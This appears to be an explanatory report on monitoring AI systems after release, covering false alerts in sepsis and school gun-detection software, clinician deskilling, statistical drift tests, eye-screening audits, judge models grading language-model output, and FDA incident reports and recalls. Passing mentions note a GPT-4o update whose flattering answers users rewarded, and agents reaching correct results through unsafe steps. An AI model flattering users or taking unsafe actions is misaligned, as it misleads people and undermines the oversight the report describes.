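Alert fatigue is a different problem, in which staff pay less attention to alerts because most of them are false. At the three Boston hospitals, version 2 of Epic's sepsis model produced 24 false alerts for every true one, so a nurse who responds more slowly to the next alert has correctly learned that it is probably false.

Schools that use AI to look for guns face an extreme version of the problem, since guns are very rare there. Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland uses software from Omnilert to examine images from its security cameras. According to The Baltimore Banner, the state's inspector general for education found that the software had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% had required a call to the police.

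A reviewer who cancelled all these alerts without looking would therefore have been right more than 99% of the time. The district can't tell from its reviewers' accuracy whether they are attentive, because real guns are too rare to affect it much. It could find out by occasionally inserting a test image of a gun and recording who notices it, as airports do with their baggage screeners.

### Skills that may fade

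Reviewers can also lose the ability to work without the software. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a tool at the end of 2021.

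The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. Nineteen doctors took part, and each had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the introduction, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used AI.

| | Patients | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
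| Afterwards, without the AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The main finding is a drop of 6.0 percentage points, from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). One explanation is that the doctors had grown used to the AI's markings and looked less carefully without them.

The study was observational, however, so something else may have changed along with the AI. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and that tired doctors may find fewer growths. The patients also differed between the two periods. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the later patients might have had fewer adenomas for other reasons.

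The third row of the table shows that even with the AI, doctors found adenomas in fewer patients than they had before it arrived. This makes lost skill alone a less convincing explanation. Either the loss of skill was large enough to outweigh the AI's help, or a heavier workload or a change in the patients lowered both later figures. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 procedures, though a lapse in attention could occur that quickly. The study is a good reason to test for the effect, but it does not establish that the AI caused the decline.

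The two newer trials, from Pakistan and Sweden, do not settle the matter because neither tested people after taking the AI away. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then compare them on similar patients with the AI switched off.

The Polish centres could look for a change in their doctors' skills only because the doctors sometimes worked without the AI. A hospital that used it for every patient would see only the combined result of doctor and software. It might not discover that its doctors' skills had declined until the software failed or missed a kind of growth they would once have spotted.

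### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Reviewers can also do their job correctly and still fail to prevent harm. On the evening of 20 October 2025, the Omnilert system raised an alert about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old sitting outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice. He had been eating a bag of crisps. Police arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed him.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. The alert went out for review at 7:04 p.m. Two of the district's safety managers and a police liaison officer examined and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the school's principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local station because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

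Under the district's procedure, only the central safety staff decide whether to call the police. Other employees receive alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes". The principal received the alert by text message, opened the video and zoomed in on the image. According to The Baltimore Banner, the inspector general found that zooming in on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". The principal noticed the cancellation only after trying to reach the safety staff and speaking to the police.

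The alert had gone to 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the police. Any of them could have acted on it without knowing that it was false, though one might also have noticed something that the others missed. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports another of the inspector general's findings, that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved.

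School officials said at the time that Omnilert had worked as intended. That is correct if it means that the software flagged a possible threat and people reviewed it within two minutes. According to the district's update, nobody took any further action in the Omnilert system after the cancellation. A manager who checked only that system would have seen a false alarm that staff had handled quickly, and no sign that police were on their way.

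Accounts differ on why the software raised the alert. An Omnilert spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image had made it look like a gun. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position, angle and movement of the student's hand, not to the bag alone. If so, training the software on more pictures of shiny packaging might not prevent false alerts triggered by hands.

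Allen is Black, and his grandfather suspects that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and does not use race or gender. That is weak evidence, because the hospital software that favoured white patients did not use race either. A direct test would compare how often the system raises false alerts about Black and white students in similar situations, but neither The Baltimore Banner nor WMAR reports such a test. Without one, the claim that race affected the alert is also unproven.

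District officials told the inspector general that administrators had been trained in person before the system went live. Investigators could not confirm this because the district provided no attendance records. They recommended training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and replacing text messages with Omnilert's app so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained administrators and police partners in November. The app may help more than the training, because it would not depend on a principal remembering a rule in an emergency.

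Police also defended their response, according to WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. Four students sued in November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the school district and the county (Eberhart, 2026, *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*). The students allege that officers ordered all four of them to their knees at gunpoint, then handcuffed and searched them (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*).

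*Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the students' claim that officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The district did have a review procedure, and the reviewers cancelled the alert before anyone called the police. It is harder to judge whether the district should have known that a cancellation might not reach everyone who had seen the alert.

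## Statistical monitoring after release

Hospitals that used Epic's sepsis model, and allegedly Rite Aid, already had records that would have exposed many mistakes if somebody had compared them. Statistical monitoring makes such comparisons routine. Software logs a model's inputs and outputs, compares recent ones with older ones, and alerts staff when they differ by more than an agreed amount. This reveals some changes within days, but others go unnoticed until somebody checks the outcomes of individual cases.

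### From the log to a decision

Monitoring starts with a log of every claim. The invented insurer would record the date, the model version, the inputs, the score, what staff did with it and, once known, the outcome. It should log the inputs as the model received them, because they can differ from those in the main database. In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held group interviews with 37 people who work on such systems at six organisations. One team had noticed a drop in the number of predictions and found that an upstream system was sending one input empty.

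The insurer then chooses a reference period, whose records represent normal operation. A winter month is a poor reference for July, when there is no ice on the roads. Comparing each month with the one before can miss gradual change. Suppose 50% of claims get low scores, 30% middling and 20% high, and every month one percentage point moves from the low group to the high one. Each month would look normal compared with the last, so the insurer would need a fixed reference period to detect that the share of high scores had risen from 20% to 32% after a year.

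The next step is to choose a test that expresses the difference between the two periods as a number, and a threshold at which that number triggers an alarm. A low threshold catches small changes but produces more false alarms, which cause alert fatigue.

An alarm has to lead to an investigation, because the same change in the data can have several causes. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online shop whose model predicts which customers will leave. Page visits by younger users suddenly drop. A marketing campaign may have temporarily brought in older shoppers, which is harmless. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger customers behave, or somebody may have altered the format of a data table, so that the model is reading corrupted inputs. The engineers can't tell which from the alarm alone, so they have to check error logs,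 the marketing calendar and the market.

The right response depends on the cause and extent of the problem. If the data feed is broken, the company should repair it, since retraining would teach the model the fault. Retraining makes sense if customers have really changed and enough new outcome labels exist. If only one place or group is affected, the operator can restrict the system, as Waymo did when it took its cars off freeways. If nobody can explain a serious rise in errors, the operator may have to return to an earlier version or withdraw the system, but withdrawal is possible only if staff can still do the job without it. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* argues that hospitals should plan ways to prevent a model from deteriorating as well as ways to respond when it does.

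### The population stability index

A common test is the population stability index (PSI). The operator divides an input or the model's scores into bands and compares the share of cases in each:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the share of band i in the reference period and aᵢ its share now. A band that grows makes both factors positive and one that shrinks makes both negative, so every change adds to the total.

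| Score | Reference share | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 × ln 0.8 = 0.022 |
| Middling | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| High | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 × ln 1.5 = 0.041 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.063 |

Operators conventionally treat a PSI below 0.1 as no cause for concern, so this change would not set off an alarm, even though the insurer would be getting 3,000 high-scoring claims a month instead of 2,000. An operator that would struggle with the extra 1,000 claims should choose a lower threshold.

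The convention also doesn't adjust for the number of cases. If nothing has changed and the reference period contains many cases, chance alone produces an average PSI of about (B − 1)/n, where B is the number of bands and n the number of recent cases. With ten bands, that is 0.0009 for an insurer with 10,000 claims but 0.09 for a clinic with 100 patients, so the clinic would often get false alarms.

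A more serious limitation is that the PSI, at any threshold, misses a rise in fraud that leaves the share of claims in each score band unchanged. Suppose the shares stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but some garages whose bills have always scored low start submitting fraudulent bills that look the same as their old ones. Fraud among the 5,000 low-scoring claims rises from 1% to 6%, so the insurer pays 300 fraudulent claims a month instead of 50. Every aᵢ still equals eᵢ, so every term is 0 × ln 1 and the PSI is zero. This is a relationship shift, like the one in Solozobov's test on loans.

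### Two-sample tests and control charts

A two-sample test calculates how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing had really changed. This probability is the p-value, and many operators set off an alarm when it falls below 5%. For shares in bands, the usual choice is the chi-squared test. If the reference period is large, its statistic is

χ² = n × Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ)² / eᵢ,

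which comes to 0.07n for the change in the table. With 50 recent claims the p-value is 17%, so the change could easily be chance. With 100 it is 3%, and with 10,000 it is practically zero. The PSI would be 0.063 in all three cases. It measures the size of a change, while the p-value measures the evidence that there was one, and an operator with millions of cases will find "significant" changes too small to matter.

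Other tests need no bands. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, but it handles only one input at a time. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare whole records or images:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are random reference cases, y and y′ are random recent ones, and k measures how similar two cases are. If both sets come from the same distribution, cases are as similar across the sets as within them, so the result is zero. Software can estimate the p-value by shuffling the cases between the two sets many times and counting how often the shuffled sets differ at least as much as the real ones.

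Testing more inputs produces more false alarms. If a model has 91 inputs and each is tested separately at the 5% level, each round of tests will produce four or five false alarms on average when nothing has changed. One team that Leest and colleagues interviewed reduced false alarms by raising an alert only when several signals changed together, such as the share of blank values in an input and the distribution of predictions.

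A control chart follows one number over time. The simplest kind sets off an alarm when a single value lies more than three standard deviations from its usual level. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is better at catching small, lasting changes because it adds up the evidence. If zₜ is the number of standard deviations by which this week's value exceeds its usual level, then

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5),

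and the alarm goes off when S reaches, say, 4. An ordinary week pushes S back towards zero.

The insurer flags 8.75% of about 2,300 claims a week, and chance moves that share by about 0.6 percentage points. If the share rose permanently by that amount, to 9.35%, a chart that considers each week separately would take about 44 weeks on average to set off an alarm. CUSUM would take about eight, because S would grow by about 0.5 a week. However, CUSUM would also set off a false alarm about every six years, compared with every 14 years for the other chart.

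*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* tested control charts on public collections of medical images, in a simulation of 60 days with 100 images a day. The charts detected a switch from adults' chest X-rays to children's and a switch from one hospital collection to another. Both changes are drastic, so the result is little evidence of how well the charts would detect gradual ones.

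### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods estimate a model's accuracy before any outcome labels arrive. Each gives a correct estimate only under an assumption that the unlabelled data cannot confirm.

The simplest way to estimate a model's accuracy is to average its confidence. If a model assigns a 90% probability to each of 1,000 answers, and such answers have been right 90% of the time, about 900 should be right. But a model's confidence can stay high on cases unlike any in its training data, as can happen with an X-ray network that relies on a hospital's metal markers.

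Reweighting uses the errors that the operator has already measured. Once the insurer knows the claims model's error rates for cars and for vans, it can predict the overall rate for any mix of the two without labelling a single new claim. In general,

new error rate = E[w(X) × error], with w(X) = P_new(X) / P_old(X),

where the average runs over the old labelled cases. This works for a pure input shift. It fails if van claims themselves become harder to judge, or if the insurer starts covering motorcycles, because no weight can make up for a kind of case that the old data lack.

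A third method assumes that only the frequency of the outcome has changed. In its home region, the claims model had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. If p is the share of fraudulent claims in the new region, the model should flag 0.80p + 0.05(1 − p) of all claims there. It flagged 5.75%, which gives a correct estimate of 1% for p.

But suppose that 5% of claims in the new region were still fraudulent and the model caught only 20% of them. It would flag 100 fraudulent claims and 475 honest ones, again 5.75% of all claims. The flag rate is therefore the same whether the new region has less fraud or the model misses four-fifths of it. To find out which is true, the insurer has to investigate some unflagged claims.

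These estimates are therefore most useful for deciding when to collect labels. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate medical AI, recommends tracking stand-in signals such as risk scores and confidence while labels are delayed, and periodically retesting the model on data from new patients.

### Silent trials

An operator can get better evidence about a new model, or an old one at a new site, by running a silent trial, also called shadow mode. The model receives real cases alongside the live process, and the operator stores its predictions, but nobody sees or acts on them. Its mistakes therefore harm no one, and it cannot affect the outcomes the operator will use to judge it.

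Comparing two models this way can require few labels. Suppose the insurer's current model and its proposed replacement give the same yes-or-no answer on 9,700 of 10,000 claims. On those claims they are right or wrong together, so the insurer needs to investigate only the other 300. If the new model is right on 180 and the old one on 120, the new model is more accurate by 60 claims in 10,000, or 0.6 percentage points. This comparison doesn't measure how accurate either model is, because both could be wrong on many of the 9,700.

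A silent trial also can't show how staff would respond to a warning, since they never see one. And if the operator relies on labels from its live process, those labels will still cover only a selected subset of cases.

Teams in two of the seven groups that Leest and colleagues interviewed deliberately did not act on their model's predictions for a small share of cases, so they could see what would have happened without the model. Two other teams said that regulation or the risk of losses prevented them from doing this.

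A gradual release, or canary, gives the new model to a small share of real users and then to more. *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, Murphy and Underwood's article about running machine-learning systems, describes two difficulties with this method. First, a model's behaviour depends on what its users do, so judging it reliably may take longer than the release schedule allows. Second, companies often run several models at once, and these can influence each other, leaving no stable baseline to compare the new model against.

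### How many cases to audit

None of the drift tests can replace looking at individual cases and finding out whether the model was right. If a model's error rate is p and a reviewer checks n random cases, the chance of seeing at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a system fails in a fraction p of cases, a random sample of n cases has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of including at least one failure. For p = 2%, this chance reaches 95% when n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3, so the operator needs 149 cases. The same sample size works whether the system handles 10,000 cases a month or 10 million, as long as the sample is a small part of the total.

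An operator needs a much larger random sample if the errors affect a small group. To get 149 cases from a group that makes up 5% of the total, it needs to sample about 149 / 0.05 = 2,980 cases. If its records identify the group, it can instead draw 149 cases directly from that group. It then has to weight the results when calculating the overall error rate, because the group would otherwise count for too much. If the records do not identify the group, the operator must either review the larger sample or first label which cases belong to the group, as the researchers who marked the chest drains on X-rays did.

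Finding an error is also easier than measuring how common errors are. One error in 149 cases is compatible with a true rate from about 0.02% to 3.7%. A reviewer would need roughly 750 cases to estimate a rate of about 2% to within one percentage point, and several thousand in each of two audits to detect a rise from 2% to 3%. Many operators can therefore use a monthly audit to detect a large rise in the error rate, but not a small one.

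### Drift tests on hospital data

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used the first wave of COVID-19 in 2020 as a natural experiment. The study drew on 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, taken before and after the virus arrived. The average AUROC of a model that looked for 14 conditions barely changed during the first wave. A maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test on a combination of the images and the model's outputs detected the change in patients, though with a delay.

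The team also artificially changed the mix of patients. The combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients aged 65 or over only when it reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. Detection also depended heavily on the number of images. When the share of men rose, the test needed 4,000 images and a 40% increase to reach the usual 5% significance threshold, and with 500 images it never came close. A large hospital may take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months.

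Kore and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone is a poor indicator of drift. They are right, but a hospital cares about drift mainly because it may make a model less accurate, and here overall accuracy held up. The alarm was still a useful reason to check the model on the new patients. In one of the simulated changes, scores for individual conditions moved more than the averages, so a hospital that has labels would benefit from examining each condition separately.

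*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) applied similar methods to the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. The two studies share some researchers. Each day, a model used 91 inputs to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The monitoring software compared the model's outputs in a moving 14-day window with earlier ones, so it didn't need data on which patients had died.

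Statistical monitoring detected shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. These shifts coincided with a loss of accuracy for some patients, including a drop of 0.12 in AUROC for those with respiratory diseases. The monitoring detected no shift when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, although that change might have been expected to matter more. The researchers detected no shift from the pandemic when they tested the period as a whole, but they did detect one in the windows around April 2020.

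The researchers then simulated a model that retrained itself after each alarm. They report that its AUROC during the pandemic was 0.44 higher than that of an unchanged model. This is hard to believe because AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had 0.56 at most, which is close to guessing. In the main tests, its AUROC for most groups of diseases was between 0.75 and 0.87. The researchers had also tried many update intervals, amounts of data and alarm thresholds, and picked the combination that worked best. Retraining after alarms may well help, but that figure isn't a good enough reason for a hospital to automate it. Training for longer also made the model forget what it had learned earlier, which is another reason to test each new version before using it.

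Shifts between subgroups are harder to catch. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* considers an eye-screening model that a developer validates on patients from many sites. A hospital then uses it mostly on one kind of patient, or with one poor camera. Counting patients of each kind would reveal the shift, but hospitals often do not record the relevant characteristic.

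### An eye-screening system in Thailand and India

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, and early treatment can prevent blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and only 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and results could take ten weeks. Google had built a deep-learning system that could produce a result in under ten minutes and was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory.

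For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease at 11 Thai clinics. The system was designed to reject unclear photographs, a sensible precaution. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Clinics told those patients to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Each image also took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. At one clinic, nurses could screen only ten patients in the first two hours.

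A drift test on the system's grades would have missed much of this, because a rejected photograph gets no grade. Rejections and waiting times were easy to measure, but somebody had to realise they mattered. The system did help some staff. One nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own, and Beede said the tool made her "unstoppable".

A larger Thai study followed the system's use from December 2018 to March 2020, with specialists checking every image as a safeguard. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports 94.7% accuracy in detecting sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports that 8% to 39% of images were rejected in Thai screening. A system can therefore be highly accurate on the images it accepts and still cause many wasted trips.

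The Aravind eye hospitals have used the system, now called ARDA, on more than 600,000 patients in Tamil Nadu, India. Google monitored it by sampling about 400 images from all its users each quarter and sending each image to three ophthalmologists in the United States. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 4,537 Aravind patients at 45 sites between January 2019 and July 2023.

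| | Severe retinopathy | Any sight-threatening disease |
|---|---|---|
| Share of gradable images | 3.7% | 10.1% |
| Sensitivity | 97.0% | 95.9% |
| Specificity | 96.4% | 94.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| Patients the system failed to refer | 0% | 3.7% |

The system rated four severe cases as moderate, but clinics refer moderate cases too, so all 146 patients with severe disease got a referral. A sample of 146 can't establish that the miss rate is zero. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that clinics have referred at least 22,200 severe cases since 2019, and a 2% miss rate would mean about 450 missed patients.

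The figures also describe the easier images. The study excluded images on which the three ophthalmologists could not agree, and calculated sensitivity and specificity only for gradable photographs. ARDA classed 20.9% of the images as ungradable, about the same share as in the Thai clinics, while the ophthalmologists rejected 13.1%. Among patients over 60, about a third of images were ungradable. The Indian clinics had a better procedure for such patients. They took up to three photographs of each eye and, if none was usable, widened the pupils with drops and tried again. If that failed, they referred the patient, so a bad photograph usually led to an unnecessary appointment rather than a missed disease.

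The sampling could establish that the system worked over four and a half years, but it was too small to detect a short-lived decline. The 146 severe cases come to about eight a quarter. If sensitivity had dropped to 80% for one quarter, that quarter's sample would have had a 17% chance of containing no understated cases, and one or two would not have looked alarming. Checking sensitivity every quarter would require many more severe cases, perhaps from the tertiary hospitals, where an ophthalmologist examined every patient anyway.

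Most of the study's authors work for Google or its partners, so an independent replication would be valuable. They say that, as far as they know, this is the first large analysis of any approved eye-disease AI after release, and they acknowledge how much work it took. Reading each of 4,537 images three times required more than 13,600 gradings, not counting the discarded images.

### What firms monitor

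Few operators do this much monitoring. Murphy and Underwood cite a 2024 survey of machine-learning practitioners in which half the respondents did not monitor their model's performance in use. Leest and colleagues interviewed groups in banking, e-commerce, financial technology and industry. All of them did some monitoring, but mostly of what was easy to measure.

| What the team tracked | Groups (of seven) |
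|---|---|
| Distribution of the model's predictions | 6 |
| Inputs at the moment of prediction | 5 |
| Decisions that followed from the predictions | 4 |
| Business results, such as sales or prevented losses | 4 |
| Results for separate groups of customers | 4 |
| Fixed rules about plausible values, such as a customer's age | 2 |

Seven groups of volunteers cannot represent a whole industry, and firms willing to discuss their monitoring may do more of it than others. Their accounts still help explain why faults last. One team took a few months to notice that a filter was discarding a quarter of its data. Another spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting several steps earlier. It had recorded the versions of its settings, but nobody had linked them to the alarms. Several teams relied on colleagues to report strange results.

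*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, of which 78 presented a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 tested the method or tool offline or in a controlled setting, and nine tested it in live use. Operators can therefore find plenty of software for detecting drift, but little evidence of how often it catches a real failure or raises a false alarm. An earlier review of 136 papers, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), found that drift and accuracy received far more attention than responsible use, which includes fairness.

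### Grading language-model output

A language model's answers are harder to monitor because there is often no single correct answer. One common method is to replay a fixed set of questions after every change. Murphy and Underwood give the example of a test with the question "How many legs do humans have?" and the expected answer "two". A better model might add that some people have one leg or none, which would count as a deviation.

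A fixed test set also omits questions users have only recently started asking, so operators grade samples of real conversations too. For retrieval-augmented tools, such as those for legal research, Naveed and colleagues recommend assessing the search and the answer separately, because either can fail. For an agent, which carries out a task in several steps, they recommend checking the steps as well as the result, because the agent can reach a correct answer through an unsafe action.

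People can read only a small sample of a system's answers, so many operators have a second language model grade them. According to Murphy and Underwood, Microsoft's Brendan Burns said at a 2025 conference that the company checks new models in its Azure cloud interface with language-model judges and thumbs-up ratings from employees. Murphy and Underwood consider these checks enough to catch outrageous answers but not to measure quality precisely.

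A judge makes mistakes too, and an operator can correct for them if it knows how often. Suppose a judge catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 3% of good ones. If it flags 6% of all answers, the true share of bad ones, p, satisfies

0.80p + 0.03(1 − p) = 0.06,

which gives p = 3.9%. Nearly half of the flagged answers are fine. The calculation has the same weakness as the insurer's estimate of fraud, because the judge's error rates may change when the product or its users do. People therefore need to regrade a random sample regularly, including answers that the judge approved. If the judge and the product share a weakness, such as a false belief about a drug, the judge will approve the error every time, and only the regraded sample can expose it.

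Users' reactions are the other main source of evidence. Murphy and Underwood call clicks, follow-up questions and copied text the only thing "known to work for sure", though they dislike leaving quality control to customers. The GPT-4o update gives reason to doubt this, since users gave flattering answers a thumbs-up. Reactions are most reliable when users can tell whether the answer was right, as customers can at a drive-through.

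There is little evidence on how well these methods work. Naveed and colleagues found that most material on monitoring generative AI comes from industry publications and vendors' claims. An operator that buys a judge model could first test it by mixing 100 answers with known errors into ordinary ones and counting how many of the 100 it flags.

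## What outsiders learn from incident reports and recalls

An operator that finds a failure through its own monitoring often has no duty to tell anyone. Customers, researchers and regulators therefore rely on recalls, lawsuits, the press and the reports that some laws require. These sources have exposed serious problems, but they seldom show how common a failure is or what caused it.

### Who knows what

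| | Usually knows | Usually does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it built and tested the model, which version each customer has | How each operator uses the model, and with what results |
| Operator | Its own inputs, decisions and complaints | The training data, and whether other operators have the same problem |
| Affected person | What happened to them | Whether a model was involved, and whether it happened to others |
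| Regulator | What companies must report, and what its investigators ask for | Failures that nobody reported, and often how much people use the system |

Suppose the developer of the claims model sells it to 20 insurers, and at each one two delivery drivers a month complain that their claims are stuck. Two complaints would not worry any single insurer. Forty complaints from delivery drivers about the same model would justify an investigation, but nobody sees all 40 unless the insurers pass them on.

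The gap can be wider for language models. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 review of developer transparency, which found that developers don't know how people use their models unless operators monitor that use and share their findings. Some operators don't know either, because their employees use AI services through personal accounts.

### Why the information stays where it is

In the spring of 2025, the US standards institute NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants complained of a "lack of incentives to report incidents" and said that much of the relevant information was proprietary. A company that publishes a failure may provide evidence to people with claims against it and give its competitors a sales argument, while most of the benefit goes to others.

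Workshop participants also said that some organisations avoid monitoring for failures because it costs money. A company that doesn't monitor has less to disclose. Even a company willing to report a failure may not know whom to tell. One participant asked where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Rao and colleagues also cite researchers who blame the lack of a central body to receive such reports.

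Some of the secrecy is justified. A system's logs may contain personal data that an operator cannot legally share without consent, and a company may have promised business customers that it would keep their data private. Removing names does not always help, because details such as times in an incident report can be enough to identify a user. Trade secrecy protects research that competitors could otherwise copy for free. If a developer describes a security weakness before fixing it, attackers can use the description to exploit it.

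These are stronger reasons for withholding information from the public than from a regulator. A regulator can receive the full account in confidence and publish part of it. The US schemes for medical devices and automated vehicles work roughly this way.

### From a hospital to a recall

Suppose a surgeon in the United States injures a patient while using a device that showed the wrong position for an instrument. The surgeon tells the hospital, whose staff must decide whether the device may have contributed to the injury. If so, and the injury is serious, the hospital has ten working days under US regulations to inform the manufacturer. If the patient died, the hospital must also tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

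The manufacturer then investigates and normally has 30 calendar days to report to the FDA. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Hospitals may report malfunctions that hurt nobody, but they don't have to. The FDA removes patients' identities and publishes the reports in a searchable database.

FDA staff look for patterns and can demand more information, but the manufacturer usually decides whether to recall a device. The FDA can order a recall if a device is likely to cause serious harm, though it rarely needs to. A recalled device may stay in the hospital. For software, a recall may mean an update, as it did for Waymo's cars.

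People file an incident report only if they suspect the device. A surgeon notices a punctured artery at once, but when software misses a tumour that a doctor finds a year later, the late diagnosis may look like the ordinary course of the disease. Such failures can therefore be missing from the database.

### The TruDi navigation system

TruDi shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the system's software would use a machine-learning algorithm. Reuters compared the FDA reports from before and after the change in an investigation published in February 2026.

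TruDi was on the market for about three years without AI, and in that time the FDA received eight reports, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since AI was added, the FDA has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and in most cases the system had allegedly shown surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

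All of these reports are unconfirmed, and the FDA does not intend them to establish the cause of an accident. The number of reports depends on three things,

reports = N × r × q,

where N is the number of operations, r the share in which something goes wrong and q the share of those events that somebody reports. The reports rose by a factor of 100/8 = 12.5, so

(N₂/N₁) × (r₂/r₁) × (q₂/q₁) = 12.5,

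where 1 stands for the period before the AI and 2 for the period after. Only r concerns the safety of the operations, and the reports do not reveal it, because they do not record how many operations went well. If surgeons used TruDi 4,000 times before the change and 50,000 times after it, there were two reports per 1,000 operations in both periods. If they used it 10,000 times after the change, the rate rose from two to ten. These counts of operations are invented.

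The share of events that people report can change too. Surgeons may be more willing to blame a device once they have heard of problems with it. Even a real rise in r could have another cause, such as a hardware fault or less experienced surgeons adopting the system.

Both stroke patients sued in Texas. One suit alleges that the product was "arguably safer" before the software changes, and the other alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in TruDi "as a marketing tool". Reuters could not verify the allegations. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two strokes are weaker evidence of a general fault than they would be if two unconnected surgeons had operated.

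Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, said the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. It added that there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the navigation system or its AI and any injury.

Integra is right that a report cannot establish a cause, but the reports don't rule out the software either, and a rise this large is a good reason to investigate. Comparing the rate of reports per 1,000 operations with the old and new software over the same months would help. For a single accident, an investigator could compare the position TruDi displayed with a scan taken afterwards. Companies and hospitals hold most of that evidence. In one of the lawsuits, a judge's protective order covers the surgeon's records, so reporters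 could not examine them.

The FDA may also struggle to follow up such signals. Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency was having trouble keeping pace with AI devices after losing key staff. The health department said it was trying to increase the agency's capacity. By then the FDA had authorised at least 1,357 devices that use AI, double the number at the end of 2022.

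### Recalls of AI medical devices

Recalls are better evidence than single reports because the manufacturer has usually accepted that something needs correcting. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors (109 recalls) and delays or lost functions (44).

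The count is larger than the number of separate faults because a fault that affected three devices counted as three recalls. A single device could also have several recalls. At the end of the study, 108 recalls remained open, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of the device's clearance. Among AI devices, 3.4% had a recall within one year, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five. A device's risk of a first recall therefore fell from about 3.4% in the first year to 1.6% a year in the next two and 0.9% a year in the two after that.

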